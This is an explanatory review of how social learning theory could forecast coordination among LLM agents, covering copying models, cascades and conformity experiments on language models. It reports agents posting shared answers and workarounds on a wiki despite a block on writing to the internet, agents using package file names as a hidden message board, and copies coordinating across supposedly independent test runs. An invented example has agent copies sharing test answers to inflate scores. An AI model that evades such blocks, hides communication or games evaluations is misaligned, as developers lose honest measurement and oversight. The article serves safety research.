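# Can social learning theory predict emergent coordination among goal-directed LLM agents?

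## What social learning theory is and what predicting AI agents with it would mean

Social learning theory is a family of models of how behaviour spreads when individuals adopt it from one another instead of working it out alone. Psychologists also use the name for Albert Bandura's account of how people learn by watching others, but the models that could forecast a whole group's behaviour come from biology and anthropology, where the field is usually called cultural evolution. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the field's mathematics comes from two books, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman (1981) and *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* by Boyd and Richerson (1985). Both treat a word, a tool or a habit much as a population geneticist treats a gene, using equations to track how copying and innovation change its frequency in the population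 from one round to the next.

AI agents can copy from one another too. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors, collusion.wiki, September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI agents shared answers and workarounds. Most of the posts were on a small German wiki, and the agents made them even though their developers had blocked them from writing to the internet. A theory that could have warned those developers beforehand would be much more useful than one that can only redescribe the episode.

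Testing agents one at a time does not fill the gap, because an agent that behaves well alone may still join a practice that exists only in groups. Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group may lack properties its members have, and may have properties that none of them has.

### Agents and the places where they meet

An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps, often with tools such as a browser or a command line. At each step, the model receives text called its context, which contains the instructions, a record of the agent's actions so far, and any output from its tools. The model writes the next action, and a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the context for the next step.

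Anything in an agent's context can change what it does next, which makes social learning possible. When an agent opens a web page that another agent has edited, the other agent's words enter its context alongside its own instructions. Through forums, code repositories, wikis and message lists, one agent's output can become another's input, even if the two run at different times or don't know of each other. An agent without a memory store carries nothing from one run to the next, so the shared medium may be the only thing that persists between its runs.

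Developers provide some of these media, and agents find others. Anderson describes OpenAI agents that used file names inside a package manager (a store of software components) as a hidden message board. The same article reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that should have been independent.

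Agents can share a goal in two ways. In cooperative systems, all the agents work for a joint reward. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing agents for collusion, notes that much of the older research on multi-agent systems concerns this case. In other systems, many copies of an agent receive the same assignment separately, and each earns its own score. Agents with a joint reward have an obvious reason to help each other, but separate copies don't. Models of copying mostly don't explain why a separate copy would post an answer for the others. They address which agents adopt a behaviour once it is on display.

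### Three rules for copying

Payoff-biased imitation means copying others more readily the more successful they appear. In *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, a review of the field, Henrich and McElreath (2003) explain that this can help because learning a hard skill alone is slow and risky, and a successful person has probably got something right. But an onlooker often cannot tell what. A farmer may prosper because of the way she tends her fields, cooks her food or sacrifices to the spirits, so people copy all of these habits, including any that are useless or harmful. An agent that reads the log of a high-scoring predecessor is in much the same position, because the log may show both careful work and an improper shortcut.

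Conformity helps when learners can't use success to decide whom to copy. Henrich and McElreath imagine a village in which everyone hunts with a blowgun except one man, who uses a bow and brings home an average catch. A newcomer can't choose a weapon by comparing catches but can still copy the majority. Suppose each villager, judging alone, has a 60% chance of noticing that blowguns are slightly better. Henrich and McElreath calculate that a newcomer who copies the majority of ten villagers has a 75% chance of choosing correctly. This gain depends on the ten having judged independently, a condition that Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019) state in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*. Ten copies of one language model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their majority may be little more informative than a single copy.

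Proportional copying is simpler than either. The copier in effect picks one visible example at random, regardless of quality, and does the same, so its chance of adopting an option equals that option's share of the examples. Which option wins then depends on luck, a process geneticists call drift. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman use the history of surnames as an example.

People easily confuse conformity with proportional copying. Suppose 70% of the visible examples show option A and 30% show option B. A proportional copier picks A 70% of the time. A conformist picks A more often than that, and how much more depends on how strong the tendency is. For moderately strong conformity, the formula in Kunst and Mesoudi's *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (2024) gives about 84%. An agent that picks A 70% of the time is therefore not a conformist in this sense, though many social psychologists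 would call it one.

The 14-point gap in a single agent grows when everyone in a large group repeatedly chooses by the same rule. Conformists move from 70% to 84% and then to about 97%, while proportional copiers stay near 70%, apart from random variation. A forecaster who mistakes one rule for the other will therefore get the group wrong even after describing the individual almost correctly.

The outcome also depends on whether conformists count individuals or acts. Morgan and colleagues consider a population in which 26% of individuals do A, but do it three times as often as the others do B, so A makes up 51% of all acts. The population will move towards B if conformists count individuals, but towards A if they count acts. On a wiki, where one busy agent can write fifty entries, this difference could easily decide the outcome.

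None of these rules requires a human mind. Evolutionary arguments explain why people might have come to copy as they do, and those arguments may not hold for language models. But the equations take only the rule as input, so they apply however the rule arose. Researchers have already looked for conformity in other species. Morgan and colleagues cite an experiment on wild great tits, in which untrained birds were disproportionately likely to open a puzzle box the way most of their neighbours did, and studies of fish and fruit flies with less conclusive results. Whether LLM agents follow any of these rules also has to be measured.

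### Convention, coordination, collusion

An invented example will help distinguish the remaining terms. A company wants to know how well its new agent answers factual questions. It starts 200 copies, one every few minutes, gives each the same twenty questions, and tells it to score as high as possible. All the copies can read and edit a notes page that the engineers set up for bug reports.

Every copy begins its answer to question 3 with the same stock phrase. The copies would do this even on 200 machines that couldn't communicate, because they run on the same model. The match comes from a shared prior, the common tendencies that make such agents act alike without any social interaction.

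Copy 12 then writes its answers to the first ten questions on the notes page. Copy 13 reads them, works on the other ten and adds its answers to the page, where copy 12 picks them up before finishing. This is coordination because each agent fits its actions to the other's and both do better as a result.

Before long, all entries have the form "Q7 = 42". The agents now search the page for "Q7", so an entry in another form goes unread. This is a convention. In David Lewis's standard analysis (1969), as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a convention is an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. The form is arbitrary because "7) 42" would have worked equally well, and self-perpetuating because no agent gains by departing from it while the others keep to it.

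Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of the regularity, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. It is hard to see how anyone would establish this for language models, and critics such as Ken Binmore reject the condition even for people. A more practical test is behavioural and checks whether the agent switches when all the others do. But an agent that copies what it reads could pass this test as well as one that anticipates its readers. Telling them apart requires a situation in which coordinating means doing something different from the other party, as when a telephone call drops and one person should ring back while the other waits.

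By the time copy 60 starts, the agents usually read the notes page before answering, and scores rise. This is an unintended collective strategy, a pattern of joint behaviour that helps the agents achieve the goal they are pursuing, a high score, but that the developers did not want because they hoped to measure what one agent can do alone. No agent has to plan or conceal the pattern. The same behaviour would have been intended if the engineers had put up the page for sharing answers.

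Whether the copies are colluding depends on the definition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses "collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, partly because intent is hard to ascribe to simpler systems. The copies' use of the notes page meets that definition. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses a narrower definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, under which agents collude against a victim when they jointly benefit at the victim's expense. It is arguable whether a company left with a worthless test result is a victim. The copies would clearly be colluding if the scores decided a contest with another firm's agents, or if the copies moved their answers to a page where the engineers would not look. It seems best to reserve "collusion" for cases with concealment or a loser, and to use "unintended collective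 strategy" for the wider class.

### Four questions in one

Asking whether social learning theory can predict such behaviour runs together four questions:

1. Will the group converge at all, or stay mixed?
2. On what will it converge?
3. When?
4. Will the result be one that its developers did not want?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If two restaurants are equally good, one can be fairly confident that friends who keep trying to meet will settle on one of them, without knowing which. One can also predict where a population is heading without predicting when it will get there. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models a population of users who choose and instruct their AI assistants by imitating those that perform well, and works out which states the population tends towards. The paper calls this analysis "structural rather than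 predictive" because it gives no timescale for any real deployment.

Timing depends on facts outside the copying rule, such as how many agents run at once, how often they consult the shared medium and how long a post stays up. Timing may be what matters most to anyone who wants to intervene, because even a correct forecast comes too late to save the measurement if it reaches the company after copy 60 has started.

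The question about developers' wishes is different, because no copying rule includes a term for what developers want. The harmless "Q7" format and the ruinous habit of reading the answers first can spread by the same process. Payoff-biased imitation offers some help with this question, while conformity and proportional copying offer none. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), which applies the idea to groups of LLM agents, notes that copying the successful can favour norms that benefit the group, provided they also benefit the individual. Where the visible payoff is a test score, such copying favours whatever raises the score, including cheating. A forecaster who knows what agents can see of each other's success, and where that measure differs from the developers' aims, can therefore say something about the direction of the trouble.

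### What would count as a prediction

In the weakest sense of prediction, a model matches a pattern after the fact. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, reproduced several group patterns in the wiki record using simple copying models with one free parameter each. Their result is informative, especially because they also measured how individual agents responded to what was visible to them. But the measurements and the patterns come from the same finished record.

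A group pattern alone can be misleading evidence of how individuals learn. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, showed by simulation that an S-shaped curve, in which the chance of joining the majority rises disproportionately with its size, can appear in a population without any conformist transmission. Many researchers had taken this curve as the signature of conformity.

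A more demanding test is to predict the group outcome from rules measured on single agents. The experimenter shows one agent an invented record in which, say, seven of ten predecessors chose A, notes the agent's choice, and repeats this many times at every share from none to all. This gives a response curve, which plots the probability that the agent adopts an option against the option's share in what it sees. The experimenter feeds the curve into a model, computes what a group of such agents should do, and only then runs a real group. The calculation uses no data from the group's own behaviour, so the prediction can fail, and a success is evidence for the model. The method's weak point is that an agent shown a tidy list of ten choices may respond differently in a group, where the same choices are scattered among web pages, scores and instructions.

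The hardest task is to forecast a new deployment before it runs. A forecaster needs a response curve for the right model on the right kind of task, and must also know which agents will see which examples, what they can learn about each other's results, and what the earliest agents will write. A developer can find out some of this in advance. The medium the agents use to share information may be the hardest part to foresee. For the 200 copies, a forecaster would have had to anticipate that answers might go on the notes page, which the engineers thought of as a page for bug reports.

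## What the models of imitation and conformity predict

Forecasting a group's behaviour from measurements on single agents requires an equation that turns one learner's rule into a rate of change for the whole group. Theorists have derived such an equation for each of the three copying rules, and the derivations show which details of an agent's behaviour affect the group.

### Copying the successful

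Suppose every agent in a large group does either A or B, and a share x of them does A. From time to time chance picks one agent to reconsider and a second agent for it to look at. If the two behave differently, the first compares payoffs and may switch. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, take the probability of switching from a formula in statistical physics, the Fermi function:

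probability of switching = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·Δπ))

Here Δπ is the other agent's payoff minus the learner's own, and s, the selection strength, sets how much payoffs matter. At s = 0 the learner copies the other agent half the time, whatever the payoffs. At s = 1 it copies an agent that is one point ahead 73% of the time and one that is a point behind 27% of the time. As s grows, the learner comes closer to always copying whoever did better.

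The step to the group takes one subtraction. A gains an adopter when a B agent looks at an A agent and switches, and loses one when an A agent looks at a B agent and switches. Both kinds of meeting occur with probability x(1−x). If Δπ now stands for A's payoff minus B's, the expected change in A's share is proportional to

x(1−x) · [1/(1 + e^(−s·Δπ)) − 1/(1 + e^(s·Δπ))] = x(1−x) · tanh(s·Δπ/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and is almost straight near zero. Researchers have since measured a response of this shape in LLMs, though to the size of a majority rather than to payoffs. The factor x(1−x) is largest when the group is evenly divided. It is zero when everyone does the same thing, because there is no other behavior to copy.

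When s·Δπ is small, tanh(s·Δπ/2) is close to s·Δπ/2, so the expression is approximately x(1−x)·Δπ times a constant. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for types that reproduce in proportion to their fitness. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) points out that the match holds only for weak selection. Under stronger selection, x changes at a different speed but in the same direction, because tanh(s·Δπ/2) always has the same sign as Δπ.

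The outcome then depends on how payoffs vary with x. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) distinguish four cases in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. If A always has the higher payoff, it takes over from any starting share. If each option has the higher payoff when most others choose it, either can take over, depending on which side of an unstable point x starts. If each has the higher payoff when it is rare, as with a shortcut through a server that slows down under load, the group settles at a mixture. If both always have the same payoff, only chance changes the shares.

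In small groups, chance also matters when payoffs differ. Suppose behavior A always has a slightly higher payoff in a group of 100 agents, with s·Δπ = 0.1. By the formula of Traulsen and colleagues, a single agent doing A has about a 10% chance of eventually converting all the others, compared with 1% if A had no payoff advantage. So most improvements die out soon after an agent invents them, and two runs of the same deployment can end differently.

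### Following the majority

In the standard model of conformity, which Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, take over from Boyd and Richerson, each newcomer looks at three random members of the previous round. If all three agree, it does what they do. If two show A and one shows B, a proportional copier would choose A with probability 2/3, and a conformist chooses it with probability 2/3 + D/3. The coefficient D lies between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of conformity. Averaging over all possible trios gives A's share in the next round, p′, from its present share p:

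p′ = p + D·p(1−p)(2p−1)

The last factor is positive when an option's share is above one half and negative when it is below, so the more common option always gains. With D = 0.5, an option that starts at 30% falls to 8% after five rounds.

Rare practices do especially badly. When p is close to zero, the formula reduces to p′ ≈ (1−D)p, so at D = 0.5 a rare practice loses half its adopters every round. This is because a newcomer who sees an adopter almost always sees two non-adopters as well, and gives the adopter less weight. When a practice is nearly universal, abandoning it becomes the rare option and declines at the same rate. Conformity therefore stops a harmful practice from spreading when few agents have tried it, but preserves it when most agents already follow it.

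The tipping point is at one half only when there are two options. With more options, Denton and colleagues show that an option grows if its share exceeds the sum of the squares of all the shares. If three answer formats start at 40%, 30% and 30%, that sum is 34%, so the first format grows and eventually takes over even though it started without a majority.

A forecaster who has measured the response curve can predict the result from the graph without using the formula. The share of agents using an option rises where the curve lies above the diagonal, because agents there adopt the option more often than its present share, and falls where the curve lies below. The group settles where the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below.

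*Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution of learning* (Jędrzejewski and Hernández, 2024) identifies a condition that must hold for this to work with a single average curve. The paper studies groups in which some agents judge for themselves more often than others. If the agents' social response is symmetric, which in this model means that it does not depend on what the agent is already doing, the group's resting points depend only on the average tendency to judge alone. If the response is not symmetric and agents differ permanently, the resting points depend on the whole spread of tendencies. An LLM agent has its own earlier actions in its context and may well stick to them, so this condition needs checking.

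### The answer-sharing example

Agents may weigh both payoffs and numbers. Consider again the copies that pass answers to each other on a notes page. Suppose that sharing costs an agent one point of effort and brings in up to three points as more of the others share, so that it pays 3x − 1 when a share x of the group does it. Working alone pays 0. Let g be the weight on conformity, from 0 (only payoffs count) to 1 (only numbers count). The change in x is then proportional to

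x(1−x) · [(1−g)(3x−1) + g(2x−1)]

*Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* (Molleman, Pen and Weissing, 2013) analyses mixtures of this kind, and *DyPy* (Nande, Ferdowsian and colleagues, 2020) builds a general version into a simulation package. The bracket simplifies to (3−g)x − 1, so sharing spreads if x is above 1/(3−g) and dies out below it. The threshold is 1/3 at g = 0 and 0.4 at g = 0.5.

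When 36% of the agents share at the start, sharing spreads to everyone if they attend only to payoffs (the bracket equals 0.08) but disappears if they give conformity half the weight (the bracket equals −0.1). The outcome changes at g ≈ 0.22, a modest tendency to follow the majority. Above that value, a forecaster who knew every payoff exactly but ignored conformity would predict the opposite of what happens.

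Conformity can either help or hinder sharing. Molleman and colleagues show that, in coordination problems in general, it moves the threshold towards one half from either side. If the payoff from sharing were 3x − 2, the threshold would be 2/3 without conformity and 0.6 with g = 0.5, so sharing that started at 63% would fail without conformity and succeed with it.

Suppose next that sharing has become universal and the engineers respond by giving every copy different questions. The shared answers are now useless, and sharing reduces an agent's payoff by 0.2 points. Agents that attend only to payoffs drift back to working alone. At g = 0.5, however, the bracket becomes x − 0.6, so sharing remains stable even without the incentive, as long as more than 60% of agents do it. The exact threshold depends on how one scales payoffs relative to conformity, which has to be measured for real agents.

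The example doesn't explain how sharing could reach 36%, since the first agent to try it loses a point. In a mixed population, sharing would have to pass the payoff threshold by chance. Copies of one model could get there more easily. If their shared prior leads 36% of them to post answers before seeing any other agent do so, the group starts above the threshold. With 200 copies, 36% is 72 agents and the threshold is about 67, a gap small enough that chance could still reverse the result.

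### Copying at random

Under proportional copying, no option gains on average, but shares still change at random. If 100 agents copy from a round in which 70% did A, the next share will typically differ from 70% by four or five percentage points. With 10,000 agents, the typical difference is under half a point. These changes stop only when all agents choose the same option, and Traulsen and Hauert show that an option's chance of eventually displacing the other equals its starting share.

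The process continues if each agent invents a new variant with a small probability and otherwise copies an existing one. Most new variants disappear at once because no agent happens to copy them. A few are copied early, and the additional examples make further copying more likely. Popularity therefore follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few variants become very common and most remain rare, even though none is better than any other.

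Such a distribution is weak evidence of random copying. *Random Drift versus Selection in Academic Vocabulary*, a 2008 analysis of keywords in published papers, calls the long tail one of the model's less diagnostic predictions, since many other processes produce one. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, found that almost entirely deterministic forces govern how first names rise and fall, even though the names' popularity looks like the product of drift. O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017), in *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, add that analyses restricted to the most popular variants can point to the wrong copying rule. In Australian data on names, a bias against novelty reproduced the whole distribution, including the rare names. Analyses of AI agents' logs therefore need to keep the entries that nobody copied.

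### Information cascades

Agents with no taste for imitation can also follow each other because of what they infer from each other's choices. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people who choose in turn between two restaurants. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has a private hint, as reliable as anyone else's. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's hint, which cancels her own, so she relies on the 51% chance and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same is true for everyone after that, so all 100 go to A.

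Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, named the informational cascade, in which people act regardless of their own information, and calculated how often it leads to the wrong choice. In their simplest case, the two options start out equally likely to be right, and people who are undecided toss a coin. Once the first two people agree, the third should follow them even if their own hint points the other way, and so should everyone after. If each hint is right 70% of the time, about a quarter of groups settle on the wrong option. If the same people could pool 100 independent hints, they would almost never be wrong. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1%.

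A cascade rests on very little evidence, because later followers add no information to what the first two revealed. A small piece of public news can therefore overturn it. A convention is harder to overturn, because each new adopter gives the others another reason to keep to it. Two groups of agents could look equally unanimous, but a single credible correction would make the group in a cascade drop its practice and would not do so for the group following a convention.

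What agents can see of each other also matters. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), compares people who see only their predecessors' choices with people who also see the hints behind them. The second group keeps learning and eventually settles on the right option. On a notes page, an entry such as "Q7 = 42" shows only a choice, while an entry that includes the working also shows some of the evidence, which makes a wrong answer easier to correct.

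### When copying pays

Agents that learn from reward have a reason to copy others when copying raises their payoffs. Schlag (1998), in *Why Imitate, and If So, How?*, looked for the best simple rule that would raise average payoffs, whatever the odds behind each option, for someone who can observe one other person's result between choices. When the other person did better, the best rule is to copy them with a probability proportional to how much better they did. In a population that follows this rule, the mix of choices changes approximately as the replicator equation describes.

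An invented case shows why always copying the better performer is worse than following Schlag's rule. A sound method scores 50 every time. A shortcut scores 60 in six runs out of ten and 0 in the rest, for an average of 36. Agents that always copy whoever did better drift towards the shortcut, because it wins most comparisons. Under Schlag's rule, the sound method spreads, because the shortcut's large losses outweigh its more frequent small gains.

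The anthropologist Alan Rogers identified a more general weakness of copying. Copiers avoid the work of finding things out, but as they become more common they increasingly copy each other, so they pass on outdated information after the world changes. Jędrzejewski and Hernández recount that simple fixes, such as preferring to copy successful individuals, did not remove the problem. Much of the theory therefore led people to expect a balance between copying and independent learning.

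A computer tournament gave a different result. *Why Copy Others?* (2010), by Luke Rendell and colleagues, describes how entrants submitted strategies for agents that had to find rewarding behaviours in a changing environment. In each round an agent could try something new, observe others, or use a behaviour it already knew. Strategies that copied heavily did best. The explanation was that agents mostly performed the most rewarding behaviour they knew, so anyone watching saw a selection from which the failures were already missing. As Rendell, Boyd and colleagues report in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, the most successful entries relied almost exclusively on copying. (Researchers have since rerun the tournament with LLMs.)

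Whether it is better to copy the most successful agent or the majority depends on how noisy the rewards are. Yaman, Bredeche and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-control of social learning strategies*, simulated agents choosing between two options whose rewards overlapped to varying degrees, and swapped the rewards halfway through. Copying the most successful agent worked best soon after the swap. When rewards were noisy, copying the majority did better in the long run, because the top scorer was often just lucky. But copying the majority is useful only to learners who share its goal. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, found that conformity harms learners when the best behaviour for them differs from the best behaviour for those they watch. Copies of an LLM agent with identical assignments have the same goal, but agents that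 work for different users may not.

Such rules can also arise from training for reward. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2023) trained a neural network to control 100 agents, each of which saw the solutions and scores of three others. Nobody told the network which numbers were scores. It first learned to copy the most common solution, then the best one. Finally, it learned to copy the best one only when that beat the agent's own, and to search at random otherwise. The network was small and built for this purpose, but the result suggests that an agent's copying rule may change during training, and that a response curve measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

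### Telling the models apart

The models leave different traces, which an experimenter can look for in single agents and in groups.

| Model | Response curve | Effect of changing visible payoffs | Importance of the start | Diversity over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff-biased imitation | Straight when payoffs are equal; higher for the better-paid option | Large | Decisive if an option pays more when common; otherwise small | Falls, unless rare options pay more |
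| Conformity | S-shaped, steepest near an even split | None | Decisive | Falls quickly to one option |
| Proportional copying with innovation | Follows the diagonal | None | Sets the odds | Persists, with a few very popular variants |
| Information cascade | Jumps once one option has a small lead | Can reverse the outcome | The first few choices decide | Falls quickly, but may return after news |

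In the simplest cascade model, a lead of two is enough to start a cascade, whether the count is 2 to 0 or, after a long run of alternating choices, 30 to 28. A conformist would follow the majority at 2 to 0 but treat 30 to 28 as nearly a tie. Showing agents the same lead in records of different lengths would therefore distinguish inference from conformity.

The S-shaped curve is good evidence of conformity when an experimenter controls what each agent sees, but researchers dispute its value in records of whole populations. Acerbi and colleagues obtained such curves in simulations without conformity. Denton and colleagues report that when Smaldino and others reran those simulations under arguably more realistic assumptions, the curve disappeared if agents preferred one option and was at most faint if they copied at random from a particular subset of individuals.

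### Assumptions that LLM agents may break

Most of these models give agents a fixed set of strategies. In the replicator equation, a strategy with no adopters never gains any. Traulsen and Hauert contrast this with agents that work out the best reply to what others are doing and so can revive a strategy nobody currently uses. An LLM agent can do the same by drawing on its training or reasoning about its tools, so deleting a practice from every log may not eliminate it.

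The copying models also leave out foresight. In the answer-sharing example, a practice followed by 20% of agents should die out because it does not yet benefit them. But agents that expect others to join might start anyway, and if enough of them do, the practice will take hold. Forecasts based on copying would then underestimate the risk of coordination just below a threshold.

The calculations also assume that learners vary independently, so that their individual differences average out in a large group. If 100 agents each independently choose A with probability 0.7, the share choosing A will typically be within five percentage points of 70%. If the agents instead form ten blocks of ten, and everyone in a block always makes the same choice, the typical deviation is about 14 points. Copies of one model that read the same page may behave like such blocks, in which case adding more copies would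 do less to make the group predictable.

The most fundamental objection to these models is that people seldom copy what they see or hear, as the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in *Explaining Culture* (1996). He held that they reconstruct it from fragments, using what they already know and find easy to think about, so retold stories and redrawn pictures drift towards certain forms, which he called attractors. On this view, a practice is stable because different minds reconstruct it in the same way, and a model that counts copies misses the main cause of that stability. The objection seems especially strong for LLM agents, because they usually write their own version of what they read and their shared prior biases every version in the same direction.

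Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd replied in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002). They agreed that transmission is often inaccurate, but showed that strong attractors can make the simple models work better. If every learner ends up close to one of a few forms, the forms can be treated as distinct options, and payoffs or conformity determine which one prevails. Nicolas Claidière and Sperber answered in 2007 that this result depends on treating attraction as deterministic. If a learner who sees one form sometimes produces another, attraction and selection both shape the outcome.

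Even a slight preference can have a large effect over repeated rounds of copying. In *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* (2012), Claidière and two colleagues studied people who filled in cards with either writing or a drawing after seeing other people's cards on display. Participants slightly preferred writing and otherwise responded roughly linearly to the mix on display. The researchers predicted from these responses that a display of only drawings would become about 80% writing after enough rounds of copying.

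Suppose, as an invented example, that agents copy proportionally, but 4% of those copying B produce A and 1% of those copying A produce B. An evenly split group would move to only 51.5% A in the next round, a shift most experiments would miss. Yet over many rounds the group approaches 80% A, whatever its starting share, as Claidière and Sperber would expect. With conformity added (D = 0.5) and the same copying errors, a group that starts at 10% A stays there, while one that starts at 50% climbs to about 98%. The first group is in a metastable state. It goes against the agents' own bias toward A, but lasts until chance or an outside push raises A's share past the tipping point, here about 42%.

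## Experiments on how single agents learn from others

To use the copying models, a forecaster needs to know how strongly an agent favours an option on its own, how its choice changes as more of its peers choose that option, and how much its peers' results affect its choice. Researchers have measured the effect of a majority on dozens of language models, usually by telling a model what other participants answered and then asking it the same question. They have run fewer and less direct tests of whether models copy successful peers.

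### What a majority does to one agent

Most of these experiments build on Solomon Asch's work in the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a standard line after several confederates all gave the same wrong answer, and many went along with the group. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, gave similar visual puzzles to 12 open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. In the simplest puzzle, the model saw a reference colour and two squares, A and B, and had to name the matching square. The researchers kept only images that the model always got right when alone. They then added wrong answers from invented participants and recorded the probability that the model would give the wrong answer too.

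That probability rose with the number of participants. In a few of the larger models it levelled off after three or four, as it does in people, whose error rate typically settles at 30–40%. Most models showed little or no levelling off, and some ended up agreeing with the group almost every time.

Current commercial models can also be swayed by others' answers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled a gap in a sentence 100 times, to show which words it chose unprompted. It then picked from a list of four words, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all chosen a word it favoured less. If the model had sometimes produced that word itself, one participant raised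 the share of times it picked the word by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. If the model had never produced the word and the word changed the meaning of the sentence, even ten participants had no effect.

A majority thus seems able to move these models from one answer they already treat as plausible to another, but not to an implausible one. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small, plausible steps could shift a model's answer further, though they did not test this. Their experiment covered ten sentences, and each trial was a fresh chat in which the model had no goal and faced no penalty for agreeing.

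Adding participants to a unanimous group affected the commercial models' responses up to about five participants and made little difference after that. The simplest copying models don't allow for this effect because they depend only on the visible share of participants giving an answer, which is 100% in a unanimous group of any size. A response curve measured with three visible examples may therefore not hold for an agent that reads thirty.

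Experiments with unanimous groups also cannot detect conformity in the theorists' sense, because the majority's share is already 100% and no probability can exceed 100%. They measure how far an agent lets others override its own judgement. The shape of the curve at lower shares determines what happens in a group, including the harmful outcomes that *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) attributes to conformity.

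Bellina and colleagues varied the mix of answers for one model, Qwen2.5 32B. When half of the participants were right and half wrong, the model almost never gave the wrong answer, whereas a proportional copier would have given it half the time. Even when only a fifth were right, the model made markedly fewer errors than when all of them were wrong. Its response curve therefore lies far below the diagonal at an even split, so if half of a group of such agents gave a wrong answer, fewer would give it in the next round. A strong intrinsic bias towards the right answer would produce this pattern. To find out whether the model also exaggerates majorities, an experimenter would need options that the model is equally likely to choose on its own.

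### When an agent's own knowledge protects it

Varying the difficulty of questions helps show how much an agent's own knowledge affects whether it follows its peers. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open models on general-knowledge questions (MMLU), hard science questions (GPQA) and factual recall without answer options (SimpleQA). The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that the models changed to the wrong answer their peers gave.

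| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, wrong | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four, all wrong | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which are likely easier to overturn, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at those that a model had kept after seeing one peer's wrong answer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

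More accurate models conformed less on MMLU (a correlation of −0.64), while model size made no difference. The correlation was stronger across the 57 MMLU subjects (−0.92), so agents seem most likely to follow a majority on topics they know least about. Bellina and colleagues also found that harder puzzles produced more conformity, but a model's confidence in the right answer had no consistent effect. They used only images that the model always got right, which may have left too little variation in competence for a relation to appear. They report that larger models conformed less on simple tasks, but also that models of all sizes showed comparable patterns.

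Conformity rates vary too widely for a forecaster to assume a typical rate for an untested model. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, the rate on MMLU ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% when all four peers were wrong. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), which covers four open models, 8% of Qwen3.5-4B agents gave in to a majority, compared with 90% of agents using a Llama model.

Reasoning before answering usually helps models resist their peers' wrong answers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the wrong answers of seven peers. The models adopted these answers 13.3% of the time when they had to reply at once and 6.7% when they reasoned step by step. Since LLM agents usually reason before they act, tests that require an immediate answer may overstate how easily peers sway them.

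But an agent that resists all influence also ignores good advice. Hussain and Nielbo measured how often models accepted a correct answer from peers after getting a question wrong. One published method, which asks the model to reflect on its answer, made models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers but accept 15.3 points fewer corrections. Step-by-step reasoning improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, on subjects where the models could work out the answer. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it had the same trade-off as the other methods. Step-by-step reasoning therefore gives an agent that reads "Q7 = 42" on a notes page better protection if question 7 is a sum than if the answer is a date.

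How the experimenter describes the peers also affects how much a model follows them. When Soffer and colleagues assigned a model to an arbitrary "Group Blue", it followed a wrong majority from its own group 16.4% of the time and a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time. A majority from another model family also had less influence than unlabelled peers. If this holds in deployments, a practice may spread more easily among copies of one model than between rival companies' agents.

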